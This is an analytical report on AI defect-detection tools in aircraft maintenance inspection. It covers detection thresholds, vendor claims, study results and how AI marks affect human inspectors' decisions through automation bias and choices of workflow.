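A detection model usually returns many boxes with low scores, and the software shows only the boxes that score above a threshold.

| What is really there | Score |
|---|---|
| Tear | 0.91 |
| Nick | 0.62 |
| Soot deposit | 0.48 |
| Shallow dent | 0.31 |
| Streak of glare | 0.27 |

With a threshold of 0.25, the inspector sees all three defects and two false alarms, one caused by glare and one by soot. Raising it to 0.30 removes the glare and keeps all three defects. Raising it to 0.50 also removes the soot, but it hides the dent, which is a real defect. No threshold shows the dent and hides the soot, so separating them requires a better model or a clearer picture. Inspectors face the same trade-off, but whoever sets the software's threshold makes the choice for every engine at once.

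The score ranks the boxes, but it can't be read as a probability unless somebody has checked it against outcomes. Of every ten boxes that score 0.9, nine may mark real defects, or only six.

Researchers measure a model's results at a given threshold by recall, the share of real defects that it finds, and precision, the share of its reports that are correct. At a threshold of 0.25, the model built by Ning and colleagues found 230 of the 250 defects in its test images, missed 20 and raised 22 false alarms, so both recall and precision were about 92 per cent. An earlier variant raised only 7 false alarms but missed 28 defects. The final version found 8 more defects but raised 15 more false alarms, which is probably worthwhile when a missed defect stays on the aircraft.

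Precision would be much lower in a hangar, though, because defects are rare there. The model raised about one false alarm for every ten test images. If it raised false alarms at the same rate on sound blades, and one blade in 1,000 had a defect, precision would fall to about 1 per cent.

The model in Waygate's borescopes also suppresses false alarms by checking each detection against neighbouring video frames, which Alhart calls temporal smoothing. The announcement does not give the rule, but a simple one would report a mark only if the model detects it in at least three of five consecutive frames. If the frames are independent, a glint that triggers the model in 5 per cent of frames would be reported about once in 900 times, and a clear defect detected in 80 per cent of frames would be reported 94 per cent of the time. A faint defect detected in 20 per cent of frames would be reported only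 6 per cent of the time, so smoothing favours defects that are already easy to see.

### From a marked area to a proposed finding

If the software labels a nick as a dent, the inspector may apply the wrong tolerance limit, even when the software has marked the right place. The inspectors in Montreal often told nicks from dents by touch, which a photograph cannot replace.

The next step is to measure the mark. For parts already off the engine, inspectors traditionally take a cast of the damage, cut it and view its outline on a projector. Aust and Donskoy (2025) describe this as slow and prone to variation between operators. In a single picture taken inside an engine, the width of a mark facing the camera is

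w = p × d / f

where p is the width of the mark in pixels, d is the distance from the camera to the blade and f is the focal length of the lens, also expressed in pixels. A nick 40 pixels wide, seen from 20 millimetres with a focal length of 800 pixels, is 1.0 millimetre wide. If the probe was really 25 millimetres away, the nick is 1.25 millimetres wide. With a limit of 1.1 millimetres, that error would keep a blade in service that should have come out.

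Borescopes with 3D measurement reduce this risk by calculating the distance themselves. In an account of its work with the airline JetBlue, the equipment maker Evident says its probe displays a coloured map to confirm that the probe is at a valid distance before the inspector takes a reading.

Comparing the measurement with the limit is simple arithmetic if the software has the right zone of the blade, the right part number and the current edition of the manual. GE Aerospace says its GEnx templates speed up the decision on each blade by combining automated and manual measurement, but it does not mention automatic comparison with limits in its announcement. Even a correct comparison would leave out the earlier polishing and planned repairs that the Montreal inspectors took into account.

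The software then assembles a report. Aviation Week Marketplace's *Simplifying Borescope Inspections* describes how this works with Aiir's product. The inspector uploads the video, the AI analyzes it, and a report shows the damage it found. Colleagues can comment next to each picture, and outsiders can view the report through a secure link. The GEnx templates label images and video automatically, which saves typing and makes findings easier to trace later, but a wrong label attaches real damage to the wrong blade. A report without findings can result from a sound engine, a dark video or a threshold set too high.

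Inspectors then confirm, change or dismiss the findings. In the Rolls-Royce system, the operator must review and approve the predictions and can adjust them. The corrections can become new labelled examples for the next version of the model. They help the model with the kinds of things it already marks, since an inspector who dismisses a marked soot deposit supplies a useful example. They help much less with missed defects, because nobody corrects a defect that neither the software nor the inspector noticed. Inspectors also make wrong corrections, and a new version can get worse at something the old one did well, so each version needs a fresh test.

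### Borescope software on the market

In July 2026 the engine maker Pratt & Whitney announced it was acquiring Aiir Innovations. According to its parent company, RTX (2026), Pratt & Whitney has used Aiir's software on the V2500 airliner engine and completed pilot projects on its newer GTF airliner engine and the military F135. Airlines and maintenance organisations also use the software. RTX says that it adapts to inspectors' feedback and "significantly" reduces inspection times, but gives no figures. AviTrader's *Aiir Innovations technology part of major upgrade for flagship borescope* (2022) reports that Waygate was already building a version into one of its borescopes to detect defects in still images.

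The figures in Aviation Week's 2023 report all come from the companies. GE Aerospace estimated that its blade inspection tool would cut an inspection from three or four hours to between 30 and 45 minutes. Aiir said that its software saved about four hours and detected 150 per cent more relevant findings than human inspectors. That would mean inspectors report at most 40 per cent of what is there. This may be true of very small marks, but the count may also include marks that inspectors saw and judged not worth reporting.

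The improvements GE Aerospace and Waygate announced in 2024 are just as hard to interpret. Recall rose by 33.6 per cent and precision by 13.5 per cent compared with the previous model, but the companies published neither the starting values nor the test set. If these are relative gains, recall may have gone from 50 to 67 per cent or from 70 to 94 per cent. The companies also describe the precision gain as a cut of more than 13 per cent in false alerts, which is a different quantity. If the gains are relative and recall started at 50 per cent and precision at 60 per cent, false alarms per 100 real defects would fall only from about 33 to 31, because the new model reports more marks in total.

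More such software is on its way. In November 2026, *Safran Opens AI Centre of Excellence in Singapore for MRO* (Comoglio, 2026) reported that the French engine maker Safran had agreed with Singapore's economic development agency to set up a subsidiary there for automated maintenance inspection.

### Drone surveys of the airframe

Drones replace part of the general visual inspection of the aircraft's outside. A drone from the French company Donecle takes up to 600 photographs while flying a grid around the aircraft, and software flags visible wear, according to AviationPros' *AkzoNobel Highlights New Drone-Based Inspection Tool for Aircraft Paint Maintenance*. A second drone touches the surface to measure the thickness, colour and gloss of the paint. With both flying at once, a team could finish a single-aisle airliner in 30 minutes. The drones cover presentation, search and some of the paint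 measurement, but they cannot open a panel or feel a dent.

Airlines have reported large time savings. In a 2019 Austrian Airlines trial, inspections using drones supervised by technicians took less than two hours instead of the usual four to ten, according to AVweb's *Autonomous Aircraft Inspection Test Planned At Warner Robins*. LATAM reported a fall from about eight hours to 40 minutes, according to a background note in CAPA's *Air Europa and Donecle partner to deploy automated aircraft inspection drones*. These reports are more credible than a manufacturer's estimate, but they may not include all the time people spend on the photographs. At 20 seconds each, 600 photographs would take more than three hours to review. Most of the saving therefore depends on people reviewing only the photographs that the software flags, in which case they will not see the damage it misses.

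Japan Airlines is checking the accuracy of a Donecle drone by comparing its images with the results of the airline's usual inspections, under real hangar conditions (Le Journal de l'Aviation, *Les drones d’inspection de Donecle s’essaient à la flotte de Japan Airlines*, 2026). This is the right kind of comparison, although it will not reveal damage that both the inspectors and the drone miss. The airline later plans to use drones to inspect aircraft after lightning strikes and to monitor paint. In the United States, Exyn Technologies, which makes self-navigating mapping systems, planned a first demonstration for October 2026 at an Air Force maintenance centre in Georgia, with regular work from January 2027. It has not said which aircraft or inspections the project covers.

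### Heat images and other non-destructive tests

In non-destructive testing, AI is often used to improve the image, while a person still searches it for defects. In active thermography, a lamp or laser heats the part while a camera records how it cools, but defects leave only faint traces in a noisy recording. *Masked Sequence Autoencoding for Enhanced Defect Visualization in Active Infrared Thermography*, published in 2025, describes a neural network that condenses the sequence of heat images and makes defects stand out more clearly than older statistical methods do. The inspector still has to decide what a bright patch in the image is. A network that suppresses noise could in principle also suppress a weak defect, so clearer images do not prove that inspectors miss fewer defects.

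GE Aerospace was also using AI in Singapore by 2023 for fluorescent penetrant inspection, in which a glowing dye seeps into surface cracks. The Aviation Week report describes improved results but gives no numbers.

### Checking finished work

Checking maintenance work is a different problem because the correct result is known in advance. At its engine workshop, the Singaporean company ST Engineering uses AI-PASS to sort and check components. Mechanical hoppers roughly separate the parts, 3D cameras compare their shape with standard profiles, and software checks dimensions and thread pitch and reads the markings. Robotic arms then put accepted and rejected parts in separate bins, and parts the system cannot verify go to a person. AI-PASS covers every stage of inspection for routine parts, including the decision, although the company says final acceptance must stay with qualified people. The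 company gives no error rates.

ST Engineering uses the British Airways windscreen accident as its example when presenting the system. A diameter check would have caught the thin bolts, but a thread pitch check would not, because their pitch was correct. However, the manager took the bolts from an unattended rack, where no workshop sorter would have examined them. To prevent that error, a tool would have to check the bolts at the aircraft, before or after fitting.

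Aviation Week's *Pratt & Whitney Launches AI-Powered Engine Inspection Tool* (2023) describes Percept, which is used to check engines before and after a lease. A user photographs or films an engine with a phone, and the software lists which parts are present and which are missing. It may report a part as missing if a pipe hides it, or as present if a part of the wrong type is fitted. Software that compares an engine with a list of expected parts is also poorly suited to finding a forgotten spanner, because the spanner would not be on the list.

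### How accurate the tools are on their own

The fullest published comparison of people and machines inspecting engine blades is *Comparative Analysis of Human Operators and Advanced Technologies in the Visual Inspection* (Aust and Pons, 2022). The researchers asked 50 inspectors, engineers and assembly workers to look for damage on V2500 compressor blades, and tested three machines on the same material. The first was a program that compares a blade's outline with that of an undamaged blade, the second was a commercial prototype of AI borescope software whose workings the researchers did not know, and the third was a scanner that measures a blade's shape with patterns of light.

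| Material | People | Machine | Time per item, people and machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 118 images of loose blades | 76.2% correct | Outline program: 48.8% | 15 s and 0.2 s |
| 20 borescope images | 63.8% correct | AI prototype: 47.4% | 21 s and 0.025 s |
| 26 real blades | 84.0% correct | 3D scanner: 100% | 22 s and 55 s |

The AI prototype missed every bent blade and found far fewer nicks and dents than people did. It was about as good as they were only on tears. It marked harmless deposits as damage in several images, yet missed a critical defect that looked much like them. It also did worse on poorly lit blades and probably on damage in the corners of the image. Its false alarm rate was half that of the people, which is a strange balance for a tool meant to point out possible damage to an inspector. A lower detection threshold would probably have suited it better.

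The borescope test used only 20 images, so its result of 47 per cent has a margin of error of about 22 points either way. The software also had to work from stills, while in practice it would process video and get several chances at each blade. The scanner had a perfect score, but the blades in that test had no built-up deposits, and the scanner does not fit inside an assembled engine.

The company's staff still valued speed and consistency highly. The machines always gave the same result for the same blade, whereas people repeated their own earlier verdict 82.5 per cent of the time. When Aust and Pons rated each method on criteria that the staff had helped to weight, the AI prototype scored slightly higher than the people, although it found less damage. They call that ranking a proof of concept, and it shows that a general scorecard can easily favour a tool that misses more damage.

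Recent models score much higher, but on easier tests. The 92 per cent recall that Ning and colleagues reported in November 2026 comes from only 12 blades, each held in a fixture under constant light and photographed about 143 times. They say that no blade appears in both the training and the test images, but also that they split the images individually at random. These statements can hardly both be true, because a random split would put images of almost every test blade in the training set, often showing the same notch. The result shows that a very small model can match larger ones on these images, but not how often it would find damage on a blade outside this set.

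Wang and colleagues used 1,639 blade images to test how defect detectors cope with changes in background, viewpoint and lighting. Their study was aimed at manufacturing, but all three change at once in a hangar. They measured mean average precision, which combines precision and recall over all thresholds and averages the result over the defect types. A predicted box counts as correct if its overlap with the labelled box is at least half of the total area the two cover. Seven standard detectors scored between 87 and 92 out of 100 when the test pictures resembled the training pictures. They lost 4 to 7 points with a different background, 9 to 18 with a different viewpoint and 14 to 22 with different lighting.

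The proposed remedy is a model that keeps adjusting itself during use. It treats its own most confident detections as labels and brings the overall statistics of the new pictures closer to those of the training pictures. This raised the score by 13.7 per cent under changed lighting. The drawback for aviation is that the model in use is no longer the one that was tested.

Some newer AI models can handle images and text of any kind and need no special training on blades. Few tests of them on aircraft damage have been published. *Towards Cognitive Defect Analysis in Active Infrared Thermography with Vision-Text Cues* (March 2026) combines images and text to analyse heat images, and draws on earlier work that includes studies of carbon-fibre composites, a common aircraft material. The nearest large test, *WildRoadBench* (2026), tested 25 such models on locating road damage that maintenance experts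 had marked in drone photographs. The models struggled, as did 15 AI agents that had to build a damage detector themselves. Stronger models have appeared since, and a test on aircraft would need to measure how accurately they locate damage as well as how accurately they describe it.

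## How an AI's findings change an inspector's decisions

Brooks, in *How Intelligent is Your Borescope?*, quotes GE Aerospace as stating that all users of the damage-detection model in Waygate's borescopes should see "an increased probability of detection". This may be true, but the model's accuracy alone does not guarantee it, because detection also depends on which of the model's marks inspectors accept or dismiss and how carefully they search the places it left unmarked. An inspector using a good model can therefore miss more defects than the model would have missed alone.

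### Four outcomes in 1,000 blades

Suppose an inspector reviews pictures of 1,000 blades, of which 10 are damaged. The tool marks 95 per cent of the damaged blades and wrongly marks 5 per cent of the sound ones. On average, the blades divide as follows:

| | Damaged blades | Sound blades |
|---|---|---|
| Tool marks the blade | 9.5 | 49.5 |
| Tool does not mark it | 0.5 | 940.5 |

The tool marks 59 blades, of which 9.5 are damaged, so only about 16 per cent of its alerts are correct. It misses one damaged blade for every 2,000 inspected.

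An AI that marks the damage on a blade usually helps the inspector, who no longer has to search for it. In a simulated chocolate factory, 30 volunteers had five seconds to spot a small fracture in a tray of 81 bars. They overlooked 33 per cent of the fractures when told only that the computer had classified the tray as faulty, and 2 per cent when they also saw a box around the fracture.

The inspector still has to judge the marked spot and may dismiss a real defect. A shallow dent can look like a stain in a photograph. Inspectors who have used the tool also have reason to doubt any given mark, since five out of six are false alarms. An inspector who dismisses one real alert in ten lets through about 0.95 damaged blades per 1,000, nearly twice as many as the tool misses.

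If the AI marks a harmless spot, such as a soot deposit, the inspector may raise a false alarm, but will probably more often see that the spot is harmless and move on. The volunteers who inspected chocolates wrongly rejected only 7 per cent of the sound trays on which a box appeared. But the inspector in the example has to dismiss about 50 false alerts for every 10 real ones, and may start dismissing all alerts faster.

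Algorithm aversion is the tendency to ignore good machine advice. According to *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of research on people working with AI, it can persist even when people have seen evidence that the software performs better than they do. Bertović (2016), in *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)*, cites research suggesting that people do not trust an aid that is right less than about 70 per cent of the time. The tool in the example gives the right answer for 95 per cent of blades, but only 16 per cent of its marks are correct. Because the inspector spends the day dealing with those marks, the tool may seem much less reliable than its published accuracy suggests.

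Following up a doubtful mark also means a certain delay to the aircraft, for a crack that is unlikely to be there. *Human-in-the-Loop*, a paper on AI-supported non-destructive testing, analyses inspectors' errors of judgement with prospect theory, a psychological account of how people weigh gains, losses and risks. The theory predicts that people will often gamble to avoid a certain loss, as an inspector does by dismissing a doubtful mark to avoid a delay.

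Most blades are sound and the tool leaves them unmarked, which saves time at little immediate risk. But after several hundred such blades, inspectors can naturally come to treat the absence of a mark as proof that a blade is sound. In an experiment that Bertović reviews, people noticed fewer of an automated system's failures as its reliability rose from 35 to 95 per cent. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* describes a related effect among trainee radiologists, who rated mammograms (breast X-rays) and then reassessed them after seeing an AI's output. When they kept the same rating but changed how confident they were, they had no new evidence from the image, and the main reason they gave was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement.

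The most dangerous outcome is a damaged blade that the AI does not mark. Automation bias includes both following a machine's wrong output and failing to look where it reports nothing. Automated systems that did not use AI have led people into both errors in aviation and monitoring tasks, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Bertović describes a flight simulation in which volunteers who were not pilots had a detection rate of 59 per cent with an automated aid and 97 per cent without it. The aid had replaced their own monitoring instead of adding to it.

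Marks can also narrow the search within a single picture. When the box in the chocolate experiment marked an intact bar and the fracture was elsewhere, volunteers missed 54 per cent of the fractures, compared with 29 per cent when they saw no boxes. Eye tracking in an earlier version of the experiment showed that people spent less time searching the rest of the tray when a box misled them. In an engine, a box might mark a soot streak on a blade that also has a crack at its root. The inspector could correctly dismiss the soot and move on to the next blade without noticing the crack.

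People can overlook even large things while looking for something else. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* describes an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched scans for lung nodules. The last scan contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule, and about 83 per cent of the radiologists did not notice it. The article suggests that AI could help by highlighting every anomaly. But a model trained only on labelled damage would not have flagged the gorilla either.

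### When two checks miss more than one

A second example shows how much depends on how the inspector uses the tool's marks. Suppose there are 100 defects, of which the inspector alone would miss 25 and the tool alone would miss 5. If the two check independently and a finding by either one counts, a defect escapes only when both miss it, which has a probability of 0.25 × 0.05, or 1.25 per cent. About 1 of the 100 defects would therefore escape.

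Now suppose that the inspector looks only at the marked places and dismisses 10 per cent of the true alerts. The 5 defects that the tool missed are lost, since nobody looks for them. Of the 95 it marked, the inspector dismisses 9.5. Together they miss 14.5 defects, which is better than the inspector alone but almost three times as many as the tool alone. In general, the share of defects missed is

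m + (1 − m) × d

where m is the share that the tool misses and d is the share of its true marks that the inspector dismisses. The result can never be lower than m. An inspector who looks only at marks can remove false alarms, which is useful, but cannot find anything that the tool missed.

Some aerospace inspections already work roughly like this. Argonne, a US national laboratory, describes a tool for ultrasonic scans of parts made by the aerospace company Spirit. The tool highlights the areas most likely to have problems, so that inspectors can concentrate on those instead of reviewing all the data. Its developers checked its accuracy against scans that expert inspectors had already reviewed.

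Letting either the inspector or the tool raise a finding also means more follow-up checks on sound blades. If each independently reports 5 per cent of sound blades as defective, about 97 of the 990 sound blades in the first example need a follow-up check, compared with about 50 for either one alone. The result of 1 missed defect is also optimistic because, as with repeated human inspections, some defects are hard to find every time. If the inspector also misses four of the five defects that the tool misses, those four still get through, so the extra search gains almost nothing.

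### Tests with maintenance and testing staff

There appears to be no published experiment that gave working aircraft inspectors an AI's findings and measured how their decisions changed. The closest study is *Comparative Analysis of Human Operators and Advanced Technologies in the Visual Inspection*, in which 50 engine maintenance staff and several machines judged the same blades separately. On photographs of loose blades, a simple outline-matching program found every curled blade tip, while people missed 11 per cent of them. The program did worse on every other kind of damage, so it might help an inspector who checked its findings on blade tips and ignored the rest. People agreed with one another's verdicts only 15 per cent of the time, so the benefit of any tool probably varies widely between inspectors.

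A study design from medicine would fill this gap. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists read 20 brain scans twice, once with AI and once without, at least four weeks apart. The AI had made at least one false mark on half of the scans. A maintenance organisation could do the same with old borescope videos if the blades have since been examined in a workshop.

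The evidence from aviation so far is mainly opinion. In *Trust in AI in Commercial Aviation Maintenance*, Miller, Holley and colleagues (2026) surveyed 102 people who work in maintenance, of whom 36 per cent were technicians and a third were managers. Thirty-seven per cent trusted AI to assist with maintenance tasks, 42 per cent were neutral and about 20 per cent did not trust it. About 29 per cent would let an AI decide without them. Although 72 per cent believed AI can make accurate and timely decisions, most of these (52 per cent of the whole sample) were only "somewhat" confident. The questions covered all kinds of maintenance AI, including software that predicts failures, and people who say they distrust a tool may still follow it when they are busy. Still, the spread of answers suggests that one hangar will contain both people who accept AI findings too easily and people who dismiss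 them too easily.

Bertović ran an experiment with trainees in non-destructive testing that resembles aircraft work more closely than most such experiments. Seventy trainees, of whom the analysis kept 68, checked a report on seven eddy-current images of welds with 36 real defects. They believed that software had produced the report, but Bertović had prepared it and had deliberately left out three defects, given two the wrong size and added two false alarms. Half of the trainees read that the software was almost always correct and the others that it was not always correct, which made no measurable difference.

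On average, the trainees accepted about half of the AI's seven errors, including 1.75 of the three defects it had missed, and every trainee accepted at least one error. Those who accepted more of these misses had also zoomed in on fewer places. Trainees who noticed an error early accepted an average of 2.9 errors, compared with 4.1 for those who first noticed one later. A tool that starts with a long run of correct results may therefore be harder to supervise than one that makes a noticeable mistake early on.

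The trainees nevertheless found 94 per cent of the defects, while the software's report listed 91 per cent. In the report, 94 per cent of the sizes were right, but after the trainees' corrections only 86 per cent were, and 71 per cent of the trainees changed at least one correct measurement. Bertović suspects that they misapplied the sizing rule or mixed up spreadsheets. In a hangar, a wrong size can matter as much as a missed defect. The experiment had no group working without the software, so it cannot show how many defects the trainees would have found unaided. The trainees had also never evaluated such data before, and defects and errors were far more common than in practice.

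*Bias in the Loop* (2025) reports a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people used AI suggestions to extract emissions figures from company reports. Participants corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction required extra work. The strongest predictor of success was a person's attitude to AI, and those who viewed it favourably made fewer corrections. Inspecting blades is very different from reading reports, but an inspector who has to bring the probe back to a blade and measure it again to overrule the software has the same reason to accept the software's size measurement. The problem is therefore partly one of interface design.

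### Circuit boards and heatmaps

The best factory evidence comes from *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024), in which 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland each judged 200 pictures of circuit boards. Of these boards, 28 had a defect, such as a missing or wrong component. Every worker saw a picture of a faultless board for comparison and a quality score from an AI tool. A random half also saw a heatmap showing where the tool had detected a possible defect.

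| | Defective boards found | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Tool alone | 92.9% | 95.6% |
| Workers with the score only | 82.0% | 88.6% |
| Workers with score and heatmap | 93.0% | 96.3% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of defective boards found and the share of good boards passed. Workers who saw only the score did worse than the tool on both measures in the table, much as the second worked example predicts. They overruled 6.5 per cent of its correct predictions, compared with 1.4 per cent for workers with heatmaps. The published figures imply that workers with the score alone passed nearly one in five of the defective boards that the tool had correctly flagged, while workers with heatmaps passed about one in fourteen. The 10 per cent dismissal rate in the worked example lies between these two rates.

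Workers with heatmaps did not detect more defects than the tool did alone. The tool missed 2 of the 28 defective boards and wrongly flagged 3 good ones. The workers usually caught the defects that the tool had missed but passed about as many that it had correctly flagged. They did better than the tool because they raised fewer false alarms, averaging less than one each. Both groups of workers took about five seconds per picture.

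A heatmap mainly shows where to look, and borescope software already does this by drawing boxes. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against giving an inspector only a score for a whole blade, but weaker evidence that further explanation would help someone who already sees a box. Senoner and colleagues had no group working without AI, so their results don't show whether the tool improved on unaided inspection. They also excluded eight of the 56 workers, six of them for running out of time. The flat boards in the experiment, seen under constant light beside a perfect example, are much easier to judge than a dirty blade inside an engine.

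The same team repeated the experiment with 113 radiologists, who looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Heatmaps again improved balanced accuracy, from 79.1 to 83.8 per cent, mainly by reducing false alarms. Radiologists found 90.4 per cent of the X-rays with lesions whether they saw heatmaps or only the tool's score, while the tool alone found 71.4 per cent. But heatmaps also made radiologists more willing to agree with the tool, even when it was wrong. Those with heatmaps overruled 51 per cent of its wrong predictions, while those who saw only the score overruled 58 per cent.

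In both experiments, each picture had a right answer. Müller, in *Can visual decisions be manipulated by explainable artificial intelligence?*, points out that many real decisions rest on subjective criteria, such as whether a flawed piece of food still looks edible. Accepting or rejecting a blade against a measured limit is less subjective, but an inspector must still judge whether a faint line is a scratch or the start of a crack. A bright patch on a heatmap could influence that judgement without changing any measurement.

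### Baggage and medical images

Airport security officers search X-ray images of bags for rare threats, and some scanners now alert them to possible explosives, much as a borescope tool does with possible defects. When *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* appeared, few researchers had tested whether such alerts help officers, so we can learn more from baggage screening about the effects of rarity than about AI. Officers find a smaller share of threats when threats are rare, as inspectors do with defects. Many airports therefore project fictional threats onto the images of real bags, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*. This makes threats more common, gives officers feedback they would otherwise rarely get, and measures how well they are doing.

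A similar method would suit borescope work, where an inspector may review thousands of blades before seeing a damaged one that the tool did not mark. A maintenance organisation could insert videos of blades with known damage and hide the tool's marks on some of them. It would have to keep these videos separate from real inspection records, because a test crack filed under a real engine could ground an aircraft or, worse, lead someone to dismiss a real crack as a test.

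The most alarming figures come from medical imaging. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists used a standard scale to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

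| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got most of the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The closest equivalent in maintenance is software that proposes a verdict, such as "dent, within limits", rather than only drawing a box around a possible defect. The experiment probably exaggerates the effect in one respect, because it left out patients' histories and colleagues' opinions. The 30 per cent error rate could make the effect look either larger or smaller than in real use. Real users would soon lose faith in a tool that was wrong so often, but they would find it harder to stay alert to one that was wrong once in 500 cases.

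A warning does not seem to be enough. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, another 2026 review, describes research on chest X-rays in which clinicians, including experts, followed incorrect advice even after learning that the system was unreliable. In pathology, the study of tissue samples, an AI assistant improved readers' results overall but misled them on hard cases. An average improvement can therefore hide worse results on the images for which an inspector most needs an independent opinion.

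Other evidence suggests that professionals doing their own job are less prone to automation bias than these results imply. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of this bias and four without. Five of the nine used paid online workers, who had no stake in tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found no bias used experts on tasks that fitted their work, and the few studies that found bias under those conditions found a much weaker effect. Inspectors who sign for the result also have a strong incentive to check. But the radiologists in the mammography experiment were doing a familiar task too, so expertise alone cannot explain the difference. Inspectors' behaviour probably also depends on how difficult the image is to interpret and on whether the tool marks a location or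 gives a complete answer.

### Who looks first

Maintenance organisations can change the order of the work even if they cannot change the tool. In the simplest arrangement, the tool runs first and the inspector reviews its marks. This saves the most time, but the inspector sees the tool's findings before forming their own judgement, as in the experiments with weld reports and mammograms.

Alternatively, the inspector judges each picture before seeing the tool's output, then may revise the verdict. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching* tested this order with people interpreting X-rays. After they had seen all the AI feedback, their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points where the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points where it was wrong. Students' accuracy fell by 9.6 points where the AI was wrong, and they ended up 3.4 points less accurate on X-rays that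 showed disease. So wrong feedback can still mislead people who judge first, particularly beginners. The losses are much smaller than those in the mammography experiment, but the tasks, readers and advice were all different, and no experiment has compared the two orders on aircraft parts.

The tool can also act as a second reader. The inspector finishes and records the whole inspection, the tool then examines the same pictures, and the inspector looks again only where their findings differ. With the figures from the second worked example, the inspector finds 75 of the 100 defects. The tool marks about 24 of the remaining 25, and if the inspector dismisses 10 per cent of these marks, about 4 defects are missed in total.

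| Arrangement | Defects missed out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Inspector alone | 25 |
| Tool first, inspector looks only at marks | 14.5 |
| Tool first, inspector also searches unmarked places as well as usual | 11 |
| Tool alone | 5 |
| Tool as second reader | 4 |
| A finding by either one counts, with no dismissals | 1 |

The second reader does better than the tool-first arrangements because the inspector has recorded 75 defects before any mark appears, so distrust of the marks cannot affect those findings. The comparison somewhat overstates this advantage. When the tool goes first, the defects that inspectors dismiss are probably mostly ones they would have missed anyway, and when it goes second, they may be reluctant to accept that they overlooked something. If they dismissed 40 per cent of the extra marks instead of 10, they would miss 11 defects, the same as when the tool goes first and they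 search everything.

Inspectors may also search less carefully if they know that a tool will check their work. Bertović tested a version of this in which the second checker was supposed to be a person. Participants evaluated ultrasonic images with 37 defects, sometimes believing that somebody would repeat the task after them. They performed equally well either way, missing about one defect on average. Bertović had expected them to make less effort when they believed this, and suggests that they may have worked hard because they found the task meaningful and expected the second inspector to be a colleague. It is unclear whether either reason applies when software does the second check, so the result is only mildly reassuring.

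Bertović also gave 55 people a report, supposedly written by another inspector, that contained 13 errors. Their own results had fewer missed defects and false alarms than the report, but no fewer sizing errors. Telling some of them that the first inspector had years of experience made no difference, probably because the report was visibly poor, whereas a good tool's weaknesses would be harder to notice.

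The second-reader arrangement also saves no search time, since the inspector still looks at every picture. This would remove most of the benefit for a drone survey, but the extra minutes may be worthwhile for a few critical blades. Tunukovic et al. (2025), in *Human machine collaborative automation strategies for ultrasonic phased array data analysis*, tried three levels of automation on scans of carbon-fibre parts like those in aircraft fuselages. At the lowest level the AI tools only made suggestions, and at the highest several models processed the data together while a person supervised. The tests on two defective parts show that each strategy can work, but two parts are far too few to show which strategy misses the fewest defects.

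## What the tools do to workload, skill and the job

Over months of use, an AI tool changes an inspector's job. The inspector spends less time searching for damage and more time deciding whether the software has marked real damage. This can relieve inspectors of tiring work, but it can also make the job duller and weaken the skills they need to catch the tool's mistakes. Researchers have studied these effects mostly with students in laboratories and hardly at all with working aircraft inspectors.

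### From searching to checking

Moenck, Koch and colleagues (2025), in *Industry 5.0 in aircraft production and MRO*, describe a system that inspects the combustion chambers of aircraft engines for cracks. A robot scans the surface with white light, and software looks for cracks in the resulting 3D model. To avoid missing cracks, the developers made the software very sensitive, so it also reports many harmless scratches. An inspector has to review the results by examining the scan through a virtual-reality headset. The inspector still makes the final decision but no longer handles the chamber or searches it.

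In the earlier example of 1,000 blades, an inspector who looks only at the tool's marks makes 59 decisions, and in about 50 of them the right answer is that nothing is wrong. The decisions also come faster. If GE Aerospace's estimate for its blade inspection tool is correct, an inspector could review at least four engines in the time that one used to take. Turning the engine and moving the probe are tedious, but they give the inspector a break between decisions. Whether the inspector is less tired at the end of the day depends largely on whether the maintenance organisation uses the saved time to inspect more engines.

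Automation researchers divide a task into gathering information, analysing it, making a decision and acting on it. A 2014 meta-analysis found that more automation improves people's performance while the system works and worsens it when the system fails. The harm is greatest when the machine makes the decision or acts on it. Borescope software that draws boxes around possible defects mostly automates the analysis, but software that proposes "dent, within limits" comes close to making the decision.

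### The snowshoe experiments

*Human-centered AI for industry 5.0 (HUMAI5.0)* (Passalacqua, Cabour and colleagues, 2024) reports a pilot that tested how this division of work affects motivation. Garrick Cabour also studied the inspectors at the Montreal engine plant. In the pilot, nine engineering students, randomly assigned to three arrangements, sorted 30 snowshoes, six of them defective. Some students worked by hand, some had an AI that was always right and decided for them, and the rest had an AI that was 83 per cent reliable and only advised them.

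Students with either AI were faster and found more of the defects than students working by hand, and the two AI groups performed equally well. Mental workload was lowest with the deciding AI. Students with the advising AI felt the most autonomy and the most intrinsic motivation, or enjoyment of the task for its own sake. The chapter, which mainly presents a six-step method for designing such tools, therefore recommends the advising version. But with only nine students across three groups, one unusually keen student could have produced the difference in motivation. The pilot was a reasonable way to prepare a larger experiment, but it provides very little evidence about aircraft inspectors.

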